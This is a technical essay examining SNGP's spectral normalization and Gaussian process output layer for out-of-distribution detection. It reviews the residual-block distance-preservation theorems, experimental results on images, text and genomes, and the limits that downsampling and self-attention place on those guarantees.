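The spectral norm of a matrix W is its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. In a residual block x + g(x) with g(x) = a(Wx + b), g stretches distances by at most the spectral norm of W, provided the activation a never increases distances.

Computing this norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so SNGP estimates it by power iteration. The method starts with a vector v, computes Wv, multiplies the result by the transpose of W, rescales it to unit length and repeats. Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv gives the estimate λ̂. For example, if W multiplies one coordinate by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, its norm is 3. If v starts halfway between the two axes, the first estimate is 2.24 and the second is 2.98. Liu and colleagues found that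 one round per training step was enough. Implementations usually keep v from one step to the next, so the estimate improves during training.

After each update of the weights, SNGP applies the rule

W ← cW/λ̂ if λ̂ > c, and otherwise leaves W unchanged.

An estimate from power iteration can be too low but never too high, so the true norm may end up slightly above c.

Spectral normalization only shrinks weights, which makes the network smooth but does not by itself make it sensitive to changes in the input. The sensitivity comes from the x in the residual block's output, x + g(x). If g always shrinks distances, the difference between g(x) and g(x′) is too small to cancel the difference between x and x′, so the block cannot map the two inputs to the same output.

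The bound c therefore involves a trade-off. A small c can push g towards zero, the same problem that Liu and colleagues saw in DUQ's penalty, while a large c loses the protection against merging. They recommend trying values such as 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 2, and keeping the smallest that preserves the accuracy of the original network. They describe this trade-off but do not report how detection changes with c. In their own experiments they chose c by the log score on held-out familiar data, with these results:

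| Task | Network | Layers normalized | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | Hidden layers | 6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Hidden layers | 6 |
| CLINC (text) | BERT | One layer after the last block | 0.95 |
| Bacterial genomes | Small convolutional network | Convolutional and dense layer | 10 |

For the image networks, c is well above 1, so the rule doesn't ensure that g shrinks distances. The rule leaves a matrix with a spectral norm of 5 unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method measures the norm of a convolution imprecisely and that other components, such as batch normalization, rescale the layers again. In 2020, they also asked whether some other mechanism keeps inputs apart. They published no singular values for the trained networks, so it is unclear how often the rule changed any weights.

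### The Gaussian process layer

The output layer measures similarity between two feature vectors h and h′ with the kernel

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2),

which has the same form as DUQ's. An exact Gaussian process must invert a matrix with one row and one column for each training example. The cost grows with the cube of the number of examples, which is impractical for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

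SNGP replaces the kernel with D random features, usually 1,024:

φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b).

The entries of W are drawn from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π, and both stay fixed during training. The dot product φ(h)·φ(h′) is an average of terms cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b), where w is a row of W. The second cosine averages to zero because b is random. The expected value of the first is the kernel above, so φ(h)·φ(h′) approximates k(h, h′) without any large matrix.

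The score for class k before the softmax, its logit, is then φ(h)·βₖ. Only the weights βₖ are trainable in this layer, and they learn by ordinary gradient descent along with the rest of the network. To get a variance, SNGP uses the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights according to how sharply the loss curves there. The covariance matrix Σₖ of that distribution satisfies

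Σₖ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢₖ(1 − pᵢₖ) φᵢφᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training examples and pᵢₖ is the predicted probability of class k for example i. SNGP can accumulate the sum during the last pass through the data. The variance of the logit for a new input is φᵀΣₖφ.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that 1,000 training examples share the same features and each has a predicted probability of 0.9. Each adds 0.09 to the sum, for a total of 90, so an input whose kernel value with these examples is k has a variance of 1 − (90/91)k². The variance is 0.01 at the examples' own position, 0.64 at a feature distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. Beyond 3 it is practically at its maximum of 1. The variance can therefore be used to separate nearby inputs from distant ones, but not to rank inputs that are all several units away.

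The variance also depends on how confident the network is on its training data. If the predicted probability in this example were 0.999, the 1,000 examples would add only about 1 to the sum, and the variance at their position would be 0.5. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the variance differs less between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

In the journal version, SNGP divides the logits by √(1 + λv) before applying the softmax when making a prediction, where v is the variance and λ is usually π/8. A large variance shrinks the logits and moves the probabilities towards uniform. Liu and colleagues prove that if the extractor preserves distances, then far from the data the logits tend to zero and the prediction becomes uniform, or nearly so, as the worst-case argument requires.

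That limit holds only for the exact kernel. A finite sum of cosines oscillates without settling at zero, so a layer with 1,024 random features cannot reach it. In a one-dimensional regression example in the journal version, the approximation follows the exact Gaussian process closely but adds small periodic waves. Liu and colleagues found that results hardly changed with the number of random features or with a better approximation of the kernel, so this effect may matter little on real tasks.

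SNGP adds little computation. In 2020, Liu and colleagues measured 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image for SNGP, 3.91 for the plain network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten networks.

### Separating the two ingredients

SNGP changes both the feature extractor and the output layer, so Liu and colleagues also trained one network with only spectral normalization and another with only the Gaussian process layer. They first compared the networks on two-dimensional data, including the two moons dataset. The network with only the Gaussian process layer remained confident in places far from the data, while SNGP's uncertainty resembled that of an exact Gaussian process.

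However, the main figures in the 2020 paper measure uncertainty by the variance of the logits for the Gaussian process models, but by the closeness of the probability to 0.5 for the ensemble. In the supplement, where all methods use the probability, the decision boundary affects the uncertainty more strongly. The journal version uses a probability-based measure for every method, and SNGP still looks most like the exact Gaussian process.

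The image experiments used a Wide ResNet and ten training runs per model. The table shows how well each model detected SVHN house numbers. The 2020 figures are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), while the 2022 figures are AUROCs, so figures are comparable only within a column.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 2020 (AUPR) | CIFAR-100, 2020 (AUPR) | CIFAR-10, 2022 (AUROC) | CIFAR-100, 2022 (AUROC) |
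|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.781 | 0.882 | 0.946 | 0.799 |
| Normalization only | 0.974 | 0.879 | 0.945 | 0.798 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.876 | 0.964 | 0.835 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.960 | 0.846 |

The 2020 results for CIFAR-100 fit the theory well. Neither spectral normalization nor the Gaussian process output helped alone, but together they raised the score by 0.041, as expected if a distance-based head needs features that preserve distance and such features do not help a head that ignores distance. The pattern was the same on the harder test of detecting CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-100, where the first three models scored about 0.745 and SNGP scored 0.801.

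On CIFAR-10, spectral normalization and the Gaussian process output each produced most of the gain on their own. But the plain network's 0.781 looks unusually low. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several passes through a network with random units switched off, reached 0.971 with an ordinary output layer and no spectral normalization.

A change of score cannot explain the differences within the 2020 columns, because all four models used the same one. This was the Dempster–Shafer score,

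u(x) = K / (K + Σₖ exp(logitₖ)),

which is high when the logits are low. It uses information that softmax confidence discards. Logits of 10 and 9 give the same softmax confidence as logits of 1 and 0, namely 73%, but the Dempster–Shafer score is below 0.0001 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. Liu and colleagues chose it because it works better for distance-aware models, so it may have favoured the rows with a Gaussian process.

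The journal version uses the highest softmax probability as its main score, and there the interaction between the two ingredients almost disappears. The Gaussian process layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding spectral normalization to it lowered the AUROC by 0.004 on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 0.011 on CIFAR-100, both within the reported spread between runs. The Dempster–Shafer score raises all the values but leaves the pattern unchanged. The Gaussian process layer alone then reached 0.984 on CIFAR-10 and 0.887 on CIFAR-100, while SNGP reached 0.982 and 0.894. The choice of score therefore doesn't explain why the two versions disagree.

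In 2020, the calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.029 with only the Gaussian process layer and 0.018 for SNGP. In the 2022 journal version, it was 0.017 for both. A better-tuned output layer may explain why the difference disappeared. The journal version adds an adjustable amplitude to the kernel, fits it on held-out data and computes the covariance for the CIFAR networks exactly instead of as a moving average. Normalization may have compensated for a poorly tuned layer in the earlier experiment, although Liu and colleagues do not test this.

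They also combined each model with dropout, with ensembling and with AugMix, a method that trains on mixtures of distorted images. Across the single models and these three combinations, adding normalization to the Gaussian process layer always raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, by 0.010 to 0.015, and always lowered it for CIFAR-10, by 0.002 to 0.007. This consistency suggests that normalization has a small real benefit on CIFAR-100 that doesn't extend to CIFAR-10. Adding AugMix to the Gaussian process model raised its AUROC more than adding normalization did, from 0.964 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.835 to 0.855 on CIFAR-100.

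The Mahalanobis distance tests the features more directly because it does not use the output layer. If spectral normalization kept unfamiliar images further from the training data, the detection score based on this distance should improve. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the score was 0.959 for the plain network and 0.960 with normalization. For CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.764 to 0.752 with normalization.

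The Gaussian process layer made this score much worse, with 0.550 on CIFAR-100 without spectral normalization and 0.533 with it. Liu and colleagues suspect that these networks keep more information about backgrounds, which makes the distance less reliable. If so, the extra information they preserve does not help detection. Subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features recovered most of the loss, but the score stayed below the plain network's.

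The journal version also tests a model that combines DUQ's gradient penalty with SNGP's output layer. This model reached 0.939 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.777 for CIFAR-100. The same layer without any constraint did better on both, with 0.964 and 0.835. With this output layer, the penalty made detection worse, while spectral normalization made little difference.

### Results on text, genomes and ImageNet

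CLINC is a collection of chatbot requests sorted into 150 services, plus 1,500 requests that fit none of them. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, on the known services and tested whether it could detect the other requests. The plain model had an AUROC of 0.897. Spectral normalization alone raised this to 0.922, the Gaussian process layer alone to 0.941, and both together to 0.969, slightly above the 0.964 of a ten-model ensemble. Accuracy stayed at about 96.5%. It is unclear which uncertainty score produced these figures. The 2020 paper specifies the Dempster–Shafer score only for images. The journal version reports identical CLINC figures but names softmax confidence as the score for its main results.

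This is the clearest gain from normalization in either version, but the argument about residual blocks cannot explain it. Liu and colleagues normalized only BERT's pooler, a single dense layer that processes the final summary of the sentence. They left the other layers alone because they thought that pre-training had already made BERT good at preserving distances and that further constraints might harm it. The pooler has no skip connection, so capping its spectral norm at 0.95 stops it from stretching distances but not from mapping different sentences to the same features. The cap may help by keeping the features on a scale that suits the kernel, which treats everything more than a few units away as equally unfamiliar.

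The genome experiment raises the same difficulty. The network was trained to classify DNA sequences from ten types of bacteria, then tested on detecting sequences from sixty types discovered later. The AUROC was 0.640 for the plain network, 0.658 with normalization, 0.654 with the Gaussian process layer and 0.672 with both, so the gains were roughly additive. The network has one convolutional layer, a pooling step and a dense layer, but no residual blocks, and it was normalized with a bound of c = 10. Normalization also raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.6%, which suggests that it acted as a general regularizer. Even the best single model detected the new bacteria only moderately better than chance.

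On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration but not the detection of unfamiliar images. SNGP had an accuracy of 76.1%, against 76.2% for the plain network, and reduced the calibration error from 0.032 to 0.013. Most of that reduction came from the Gaussian process layer, which alone lowered the error to 0.017. Spectral normalization alone raised it to 0.079. SNGP thus scaled to a thousand classes with almost no loss of accuracy, which Liu and colleagues could not achieve with DUQ.

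### How a 2026 survey describes the method

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes SNGP's features as approximately distance-preserving, so that inputs far from the training data remain far from it in feature space. It says that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and detection while using close to the resources of one network. But its comparison table lists detection only as medium to high, where "high" means comparable to a deep ensemble.

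The journal results only partly support the stronger description. SNGP detected SVHN better than an ensemble of ten, scoring 0.960 against 0.947 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.846 against 0.812 after training on CIFAR-100. The ensemble was better at telling CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart, scoring 0.914 against 0.902 and 0.814 against 0.798, and was more accurate on both datasets.

The survey lists two disadvantages of SNGP: it needs spectral normalization, and it relies on a single trained solution, whereas an ensemble has several. The survey doesn't mention that the Gaussian process layer alone did about as well on CIFAR-10. It cites only the journal paper by Liu and colleagues as evidence for its rating.

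## What the theorem on residual blocks guarantees

The case for spectral normalization in SNGP rests on a theorem about residual blocks. Take a block f(x) = x + g(x) in which g has Lipschitz constant a, meaning that g never stretches a distance by more than a factor of a. If a is below 1, then for all inputs x and x′

(1 − a)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a)‖x − x′‖.

DUQ's penalty acts only around the training images, whereas a bound on the weights of g holds for every input.

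### The proof

Bartlett, Evans and Long (2018), in *Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions*, give a short proof. The difference between two outputs is

f(x) − f(x′) = (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′)).

The first bracket has length ‖x − x′‖, and the second has length at most a‖x − x′‖. By the triangle inequality, the length of their sum lies between the difference and the sum of their lengths, which gives both bounds. The skip connection carries the whole difference between the inputs forward, and g can cancel at most a fraction a of it.

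Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, express the lower bound differently: the block has an inverse, and the inverse stretches distances by at most 1/(1 − a). In a sequence of n blocks, each block starts from the distances that the previous one produced, so the constants multiply:

L₁ = (1 − a)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + a)ⁿ.

The constants L₁ and L₂ cannot be improved without further assumptions. The residual block with g(x₁, x₂) = (ax₁, −ax₂) multiplies the first coordinate by 1 + a and the second by 1 − a, so a stack of such blocks attains both constants.

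*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the lower constant as 1/(1 + a), which is wrong. If g(x) = −ax, then f(x) = (1 − a)x. With a = 0.5, this block halves every distance, but the printed bound implies that every distance stays at least two-thirds of its original size. The expression 1/(1 + a) is a valid lower constant for the inverse of f, which may explain the error. The paper's later argument needs only some positive constant, so the error does not affect it.

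The difference matters most when a is close to 1, where the printed bound approaches one half and the correct one approaches zero. At a = 1 the block may have g(x) = −x, which gives f(x) = 0 for every input. Liu and colleagues include a = 1 in both versions of their theorem and still describe the network as distance-preserving, although L₁ is then zero.

### What the constants give a detector

Suppose that every familiar input lies within a distance r of some training example, and that every OoD input lies at least D from all of them. A score based on the distance to the nearest training features is then certain to separate the two groups if

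D/r > L₂/L₁ = ((1 + a)/(1 − a))ⁿ.

If D/r is below L₂/L₁, a network that meets every condition of the theorem can still rank the inputs wrongly. This happens with the two-coordinate blocks above when the only training example is at the origin. The familiar input (r, 0) scores (1 + a)ⁿr and the OoD input (0, D) scores (1 − a)ⁿD, which is lower for every such D/r.

For ten blocks, the constants are as follows.

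| a | L₁ | L₂ | D/r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 | 6 trillion |

With a = 0.9, the theorem guarantees only that two images 50 units apart have features at least five billionths of a unit apart. SNGP's kernel has effectively the same value at that distance as at zero, so its Gaussian process could be as confident about one image as about the other.

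To guarantee separation at D/r = 2 with ten blocks, a must be below about 0.035. Each block can then change the difference between two inputs by at most about 3.5% of its length. Depth can compensate for how strictly this limits a classifier. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a composition of m near-identity maps can represent any sufficiently smooth bi-Lipschitz map on a bounded region, as long as the map does not mirror the space. The Lipschitz constant that each learned part needs falls in proportion to (log m)/m.

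Their result also shows how loose the product of the constants can be. If each of the m blocks has a = C(log m)/m, the guaranteed ratio L₂/L₁ grows roughly as m²ᶜ. The guarantee therefore worsens as the function is split into more blocks, although the function and its true ratio stay the same.

Real networks may do much better than these worst-case constants, which are reached only if every block shrinks the same difference as far as the bound allows while stretching another. Trained blocks may act on different directions.

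To see how trained blocks behave, Smith and colleagues trained small Wide ResNets on FashionMNIST and compared pairs of images at four places in each network. They checked whether g shrank the coarse part (the low spatial frequencies) of the difference between the images in each pair. It always did when the spectral norm bound c was below 1. With c = 6, it did for at least 92% of the pairs at each place, though the bound did not require it. On CIFAR-10, networks with a loose bound often failed this check early in training but mostly passed it by the end, a change that Smith and colleagues cannot explain.

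This is encouraging about trained networks, but it only weakly supports spectral normalization, because networks without any normalization also passed for at least 86% of pairs. The check also tests only whether g shrinks a difference. Factors of 0.99 and 0.1 both pass, so the results don't show how large L₁ is.

### Bounds above 1

SNGP's image networks used c = 6. DUE, a later method that also puts a Gaussian process on the features, used c = 3. The theorem gives no lower bound for either value. If a block contains two convolutions, each with a norm of up to 6, g can stretch distances by a factor of up to 36. The constraint also permits g(x) = −x, which makes the block's output, x + g(x), zero for every input.

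A block can avoid collapse even when the Lipschitz constant of g is large. If g(x) = 5x, for example, the block computes 6x, which multiplies every distance by 6. Behrmann and colleagues note that a constant below 1 is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary. With c raised above 1, the theorem no longer rules out collapse, so whether it occurs has to be measured.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes how gradients fade in networks whose layers never stretch a distance, which limits the functions they can learn. The same can happen inside g, where three layers with norms of at most 0.9 give a constant of at most 0.73. This helps explain why people loosen strict bounds. However, Behrmann and colleagues kept every block's Lipschitz constant below 1 and report accuracy on a par with ordinary ResNets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accurate image classification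 therefore does not always require a bound as high as 6.

### Convolutions and normalization layers

The norm of a convolution is harder to control than that of an ordinary weight matrix. A convolution applies one small filter at every position in an image, so its full matrix is very large and contains many copies of the filter. It takes less computation to reshape the filter into a small matrix and use the norm of that. For the one-dimensional filter (1, 1, 1), the small matrix has a norm of √3, about 1.7. But the convolution multiplies the values of a long constant signal by 3, so its true norm is about 3.

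Behrmann and colleagues run power iteration on the convolution itself. As in SNGP, the estimate can be too low, but they can use a Fourier transform to compute the exact singular values after training. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use the same approximate method in DUE for filters larger than 1×1. According to *Invertible ResNets for Inverse Imaging Problems* (2024), small numerical errors can break the condition when the intended constant is very close to 1.

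Errors in the other direction occur when several layers make up g. The product of their norms is an upper bound on g's Lipschitz constant, but it can far exceed that constant because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. A network might therefore satisfy the theorem's condition even when the product exceeds 1. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) note in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, so no efficient general method is known.

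Batch normalization is a more direct problem. For each channel of a feature map, it subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by a learned number γ. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to the standard deviation across the channels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured this constant in 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalization and found values up to about 12. The ratio was above 1 in 95% of the channels. If a convolution has a norm of 0.9 and the batch normalization after it has a constant of 12, the two together could stretch distances by a factor of up to 10.8.

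Batch normalization can cancel the constraint. If spectral normalization halves the weights of a convolution, the outputs and their standard deviation halve too. A batch normalization layer directly after the convolution divides by that smaller standard deviation, so its output is the same as it would have been without the halving, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. SNGP applies spectral normalization to the convolutions but does not constrain the batch normalization layers. DUE also limits γ, which gives the whole network an upper Lipschitz bound, but with c = 3 a lower bound is still not guaranteed.

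In the 2020 SNGP experiments, Liu and colleagues added a further step of this kind after the extractor, applying layer normalization to the features before the Gaussian process. It subtracts the mean of a feature vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the vectors z and 2z become practically identical. The lower bound therefore fails even if every earlier block preserved distances perfectly. The lost scale may be informative, since Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images often produce small features. But Liu and colleagues report that performance was not sensitive to the settings of this step, so the practical loss may be small.

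The theorem also assumes that a block has as many outputs as inputs, which is not true of the layers that shrink an image inside a classifier.

### Self-attention

Liu and colleagues present SNGP as suitable for Transformers as well as ResNets, because both consist of residual blocks. But many of the blocks in a Transformer contain self-attention, which replaces each element of a sequence, such as a word or an image patch, with a weighted average of all the elements. The weights depend on dot products between the elements.

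Kim and colleagues proved that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Suppose each element of the input sequence is a single number and element i gives element j a weight proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). If xᵢ = 0, all these weights are equal, and the output for element i changes with xᵢ at a rate of 1/N plus the variance of the N elements. For the sequence (0, s, −s), the rate at the first element is 1/3 + 2s²/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The more spread out the other elements are, the faster a small change in xᵢ shifts the weights among them.

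Self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, but the constant depends on their range. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds for self-attention require bounded inputs. The lower bound on a residual block also requires the constant to be below 1. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), attention has a Lipschitz bound of 1 if its input vectors have unit norm, but the bound may be larger otherwise. With a constant of 1, the residual theorem's lower constant is zero, so a designer would have to scale the attention output down further.

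Kim and colleagues propose a form of attention whose weights depend on squared distances instead of dot products. Its Lipschitz constant is finite on all inputs, but their bound on that constant for Euclidean distance grows roughly as √N log N, where N is the sequence length. To get a constant below 1, a designer must divide the output by this bound, which weakens attention on long sequences.

SNGP's chatbot experiment left BERT's attention blocks unconstrained, so it did not test the theorem on a Transformer.

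Small, fully connected networks come closer to the theorem's conditions. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses residual connections and spectral normalization in networks about ten units wide and five layers deep. These networks feed a Gaussian process that predicts many related quantities. With a = 0.5, the ratio L₂/L₁ is 243 for five blocks, compared with 59,000 for ten. The paper gives only the upper constant, (1 + c) raised to the number of layers. That constant holds for any c, whereas the lower one requires c below 1.

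### Which distance the theorem preserves

Even a network that met all these conditions would preserve only Euclidean distance. The skip connection passes x itself forward, so the theorem must use the same norm for inputs and features. The spectral norm limits stretching in Euclidean distance, so for images the preserved distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, or the same quantity after an initial convolution.

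In the journal version, Liu and colleagues state the theorem for a general distance d(x, x′), which could be a semantic one. A block with g = 0 shows that this is too general. Its output is x, and it meets the condition for every positive a, however small, so the theorem would imply that d(x, x′) equals the Euclidean distance ‖x − x′‖. If the constraint favours a more meaningful distance in practice, as they claim, the explanation must involve training as well as the theorem.

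For example, a greyscale photograph of an empty road might have 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1. If horizontally neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.2, shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel produces an image about 0.2 × √1024 = 6.4 units from the original. Adding a brick that covers 4 by 4 pixels of the road in the original photograph changes 16 pixels by at most 1 each, so the new image is at most 4 units away.

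When the original is the only training example, the shifted road is familiar in any ordinary sense and the road with the brick is not. But D/r is at most 4/6.4, or 0.63, and L₂/L₁ is never below 1, so the separation condition cannot hold. A network that preserved pixel distance perfectly would always give the shifted road the higher uncertainty score.

To score the brick higher than the shift, the network must stretch the difference the brick makes at least 1.6 times as much as the difference the shift makes, which is possible only if L₂/L₁ is at least 1.6. If the constraint keeps the ratio below that, the network must rank the two wrongly. A looser constraint allows the right ranking but does not ensure it.

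Liu and colleagues expect the two bounds to favour meaningful changes over pixel noise, but neither bound distinguishes between them. Noise of 0.1 per pixel moves the road image by 3.2 units, nearly as far as the brick does. An upper bound that limits the effect of this noise therefore limits the effect of the brick almost as tightly, and a lower bound that preserves the effect of the brick also preserves that of the noise.

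Training can teach a network which input changes matter. Liu and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks on randomly shifted and mirrored images, which rewards a network for treating a shifted picture like the original. If labels depend on objects of a certain kind, training also rewards sensitivity to those objects. But an unfamiliar object may share no useful features with the training classes, in which case training doesn't reward the network for representing it. The lower bound would then be the only protection, and with ten blocks at a = 0.9, the minimum feature distance it guarantees for the brick is at most 0.4 billionths.

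Preserving pixel distance makes more sense if the constraint is meant only to prevent total collapse, leaving the labels to shape the features within wide limits. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues similarly call strict preservation impossible in practice and probably undesirable. But with such wide limits the separation condition is of little use, and only experiments can show whether detection improves.

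Text has the same problem. A Transformer receives a sentence as a list of vectors, one for each word or part of a word, and Euclidean distance compares these lists position by position. Adding "please" at the start of a request moves every later word by one position and changes almost the whole list, whereas replacing "book" with "cancel" reverses the request but changes only one vector.

The two moons dataset avoids the difficulty because "unfamiliar" there is defined as far from the crescents in Euclidean distance. Good uncertainty maps on two moons are evidence that a constraint can prevent collapse, but they cannot show that the distance it preserves is suitable for photographs or sentences.

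## Why a network that shrinks its input cannot preserve every distance

The residual-block bounds assume that the output has as many numbers as the input, but image classifiers reduce that number. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the Wide ResNet in SNGP turns it into 640 features. Smith and colleagues showed that no feature extractor with fewer outputs than inputs can be bi-Lipschitz, however tightly its weights are constrained.

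### The dimension theorem

Their theorem states that if m is smaller than n, no map from n-dimensional space to m-dimensional space is bi-Lipschitz. The simplest case is a map from the plane to a line. The upper Lipschitz bound makes the map continuous, so its value changes without jumps along any circle in the plane. The value must lose whatever it gained by the end of a full turn, so it is the same at two different points on the circle, which the lower bound forbids.

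The general proof uses Brouwer's invariance of domain theorem. If a map from an open region of n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space is continuous and one-to-one (no two points share an output), its image is also open, meaning that every point of the image is surrounded by a small ball contained in the image. Suppose a bi-Lipschitz map sent such a region into a space of m dimensions, with m < n. Its upper bound would make it continuous and its lower bound would make it one-to-one, so appending n − m zeros to its output would give a map that meets the theorem's conditions. But every output would end in a zero, and any small change to that last number would give a point outside the image. The image would therefore contain no ball, which contradicts the theorem, so no such bi-Lipschitz map exists.

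The argument holds in any open region, so it still applies when pixels are limited to a fixed range. Smith and colleagues do not claim that the mathematics is new, only that papers on deterministic uncertainty had overlooked it. In the journal version of SNGP, Liu and colleagues list equal dimensions among the conditions of their theorem on residual blocks, but their image classifiers do not meet that condition.

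Some later papers still overstate what spectral normalization guarantees. Mukhoti and colleagues cite the analysis by Smith and colleagues to support the claim that it leads to bi-Lipschitz networks, but the theorem rules this out for the ResNets that Mukhoti and colleagues use. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* describes spectral normalization with Lipschitz activations as sufficient for the bi-Lipschitz property in any residual architecture.

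Other papers are more careful in their claims. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) claims only an upper bound, and only for the output head. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) certifies both bounds for three separate components of an SNGP image model, after setting c below 1 and removing batch normalization from the residual branches. A whole classifier that has fewer features than pixels cannot satisfy both bounds.

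### Moving along directions the Jacobian ignores

The topological proof shows that some inputs share features, but it does not give a way to find them. Smith and colleagues add an argument that suggests one. For a small step t, f(x + t) is approximately f(x) + J(x)t, where the Jacobian J(x) has m rows and n columns. There are at least n − m independent directions in which J(x)t is zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with 640 features there are at least 2,432 such directions.

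A step of length ε in a direction that the Jacobian maps to zero changes the features only by an amount of order ε². After k such steps, recomputing the Jacobian at each one, the path has length kε and the features have changed by an amount of order kε². For a fixed path length, smaller steps make the change in the features as small as desired.

The map f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² illustrates this. At (1, 0) its Jacobian maps vertical steps to zero, and a vertical step of 0.01 raises f from 1 to only 1.0001. After 314 such steps, each perpendicular to the current radius, the input has moved halfway round the origin and is about 2 units from its starting point, but f has risen only to 1.03. If the same half-turn is made in steps a tenth as long, f ends at 1.003.

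The argument has a gap, because a long path can end near its start. This path would return to its start after another 314 steps. Smith and colleagues require that no two steps point in opposing directions, but k mutually perpendicular steps of length ε end only √k·ε from the start, not kε. They acknowledge that this argument is less precise than their proof.

The Borsuk–Ulam theorem states that a continuous map from a sphere in m + 1 dimensions to m numbers gives the same output at some pair of opposite points. If a network computes m features from an input with more than m dimensions, the input space contains such spheres of every size, so for any distance there are two inputs that far apart with identical features. These inputs may not be valid images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest sphere around uniform grey that stays within the range has a radius of 0.5, so this argument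 guarantees identical features only for two valid images 1 unit apart. Whether natural images that look different also have identical features depends on the trained network.

### What downsampling removes

Because the bi-Lipschitz argument fails for these networks, Smith and colleagues looked for a weaker property that the networks might still have. They start with the layers that shrink an image. A strided convolution, the usual choice in ResNets, moves its filter two pixels at a time instead of one. This gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by dropping every second row and column. Pooling layers are also equivalent to a full-size operation followed by dropping pixels.

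For example, keeping only the first and third pixels turns both (0, 2, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0). The original rows differed in their fine stripes and in their averages, 1 and 0. Dropping pixels turned the stripes into a uniform value that cancelled the difference in averages. This effect, in which fine patterns reappear as coarse ones, is called aliasing.

Applying a blur filter before the dropping step prevents this. Averaging neighbouring pixels first (and treating the row as a loop) gives (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the coarse difference remains. Halving the number of values still discards half the dimensions, but the blur ensures that the lost half consists of fine detail.

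By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, an image that has been halved once can represent only stripes whose full light-dark cycle spans at least four original pixels. After two halvings the minimum is eight pixels, so a photograph 32 pixels wide keeps at most four cycles across its width.

### The result on coarse differences

Downsampling keeps coarse differences, but the residual blocks could still lose them. A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own factor and batch normalization rescales a whole channel, so neither can turn fine detail into coarse detail. A ReLU is harder to analyse because it multiplies the image by a mask of ones and zeros, which mixes frequencies.

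Smith and colleagues call a difference between two feature maps low-frequency dominated if its lowest band of frequencies is stronger than any other band of the same width. Their lemma states that a ReLU cannot enlarge the coarse part of such a difference. If the Lipschitz constant of g is also below 1, then g shrinks the coarse part by some factor L below 1. The triangle inequality then gives, for a block f(x) = x + g(x),

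‖H(f(x)) − H(f(x′))‖ ≥ (1 − L)‖H(x) − H(x′)‖,

where H is a filter that removes everything above the cutoff. A blurred downsampling step leaves the remaining frequencies alone, so this bound would survive it.

For a whole network, low frequencies must continue to dominate the difference in every intermediate layer. Smith and colleagues do not prove that this happens, and they conclude from their experiments that a proof would require further assumptions or changes to the architecture.

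The result for a single block also fails as stated. One counterexample is the block f(x) = x − 0.75·ReLU(x), applied to a row of four feature values. Its learned part has a Lipschitz constant of 0.75. The inputs x = (4, 4, 4, −4) and x′ = (0, 0, 0, −1) differ by (4, 4, 4, −3), whose Fourier transform has size 9 at frequency zero and 7 at each of the others, so the lowest frequency dominates. The outputs are (1, 1, 1, −4) and (0, 0, 0, −1). Both sum to −1, so a later layer that averages the four values gives the same result for both, although the averages of the inputs were 2 and −0.25.

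The ReLU causes this by setting the last entry of both rows to zero, which removes the difference of −3 that had partly offset the positive differences. The sum of the differences therefore grows from 9 to 12, contrary to the lemma. The proof does not account for this because it uses only the sizes of the frequency components, not how they cancel.

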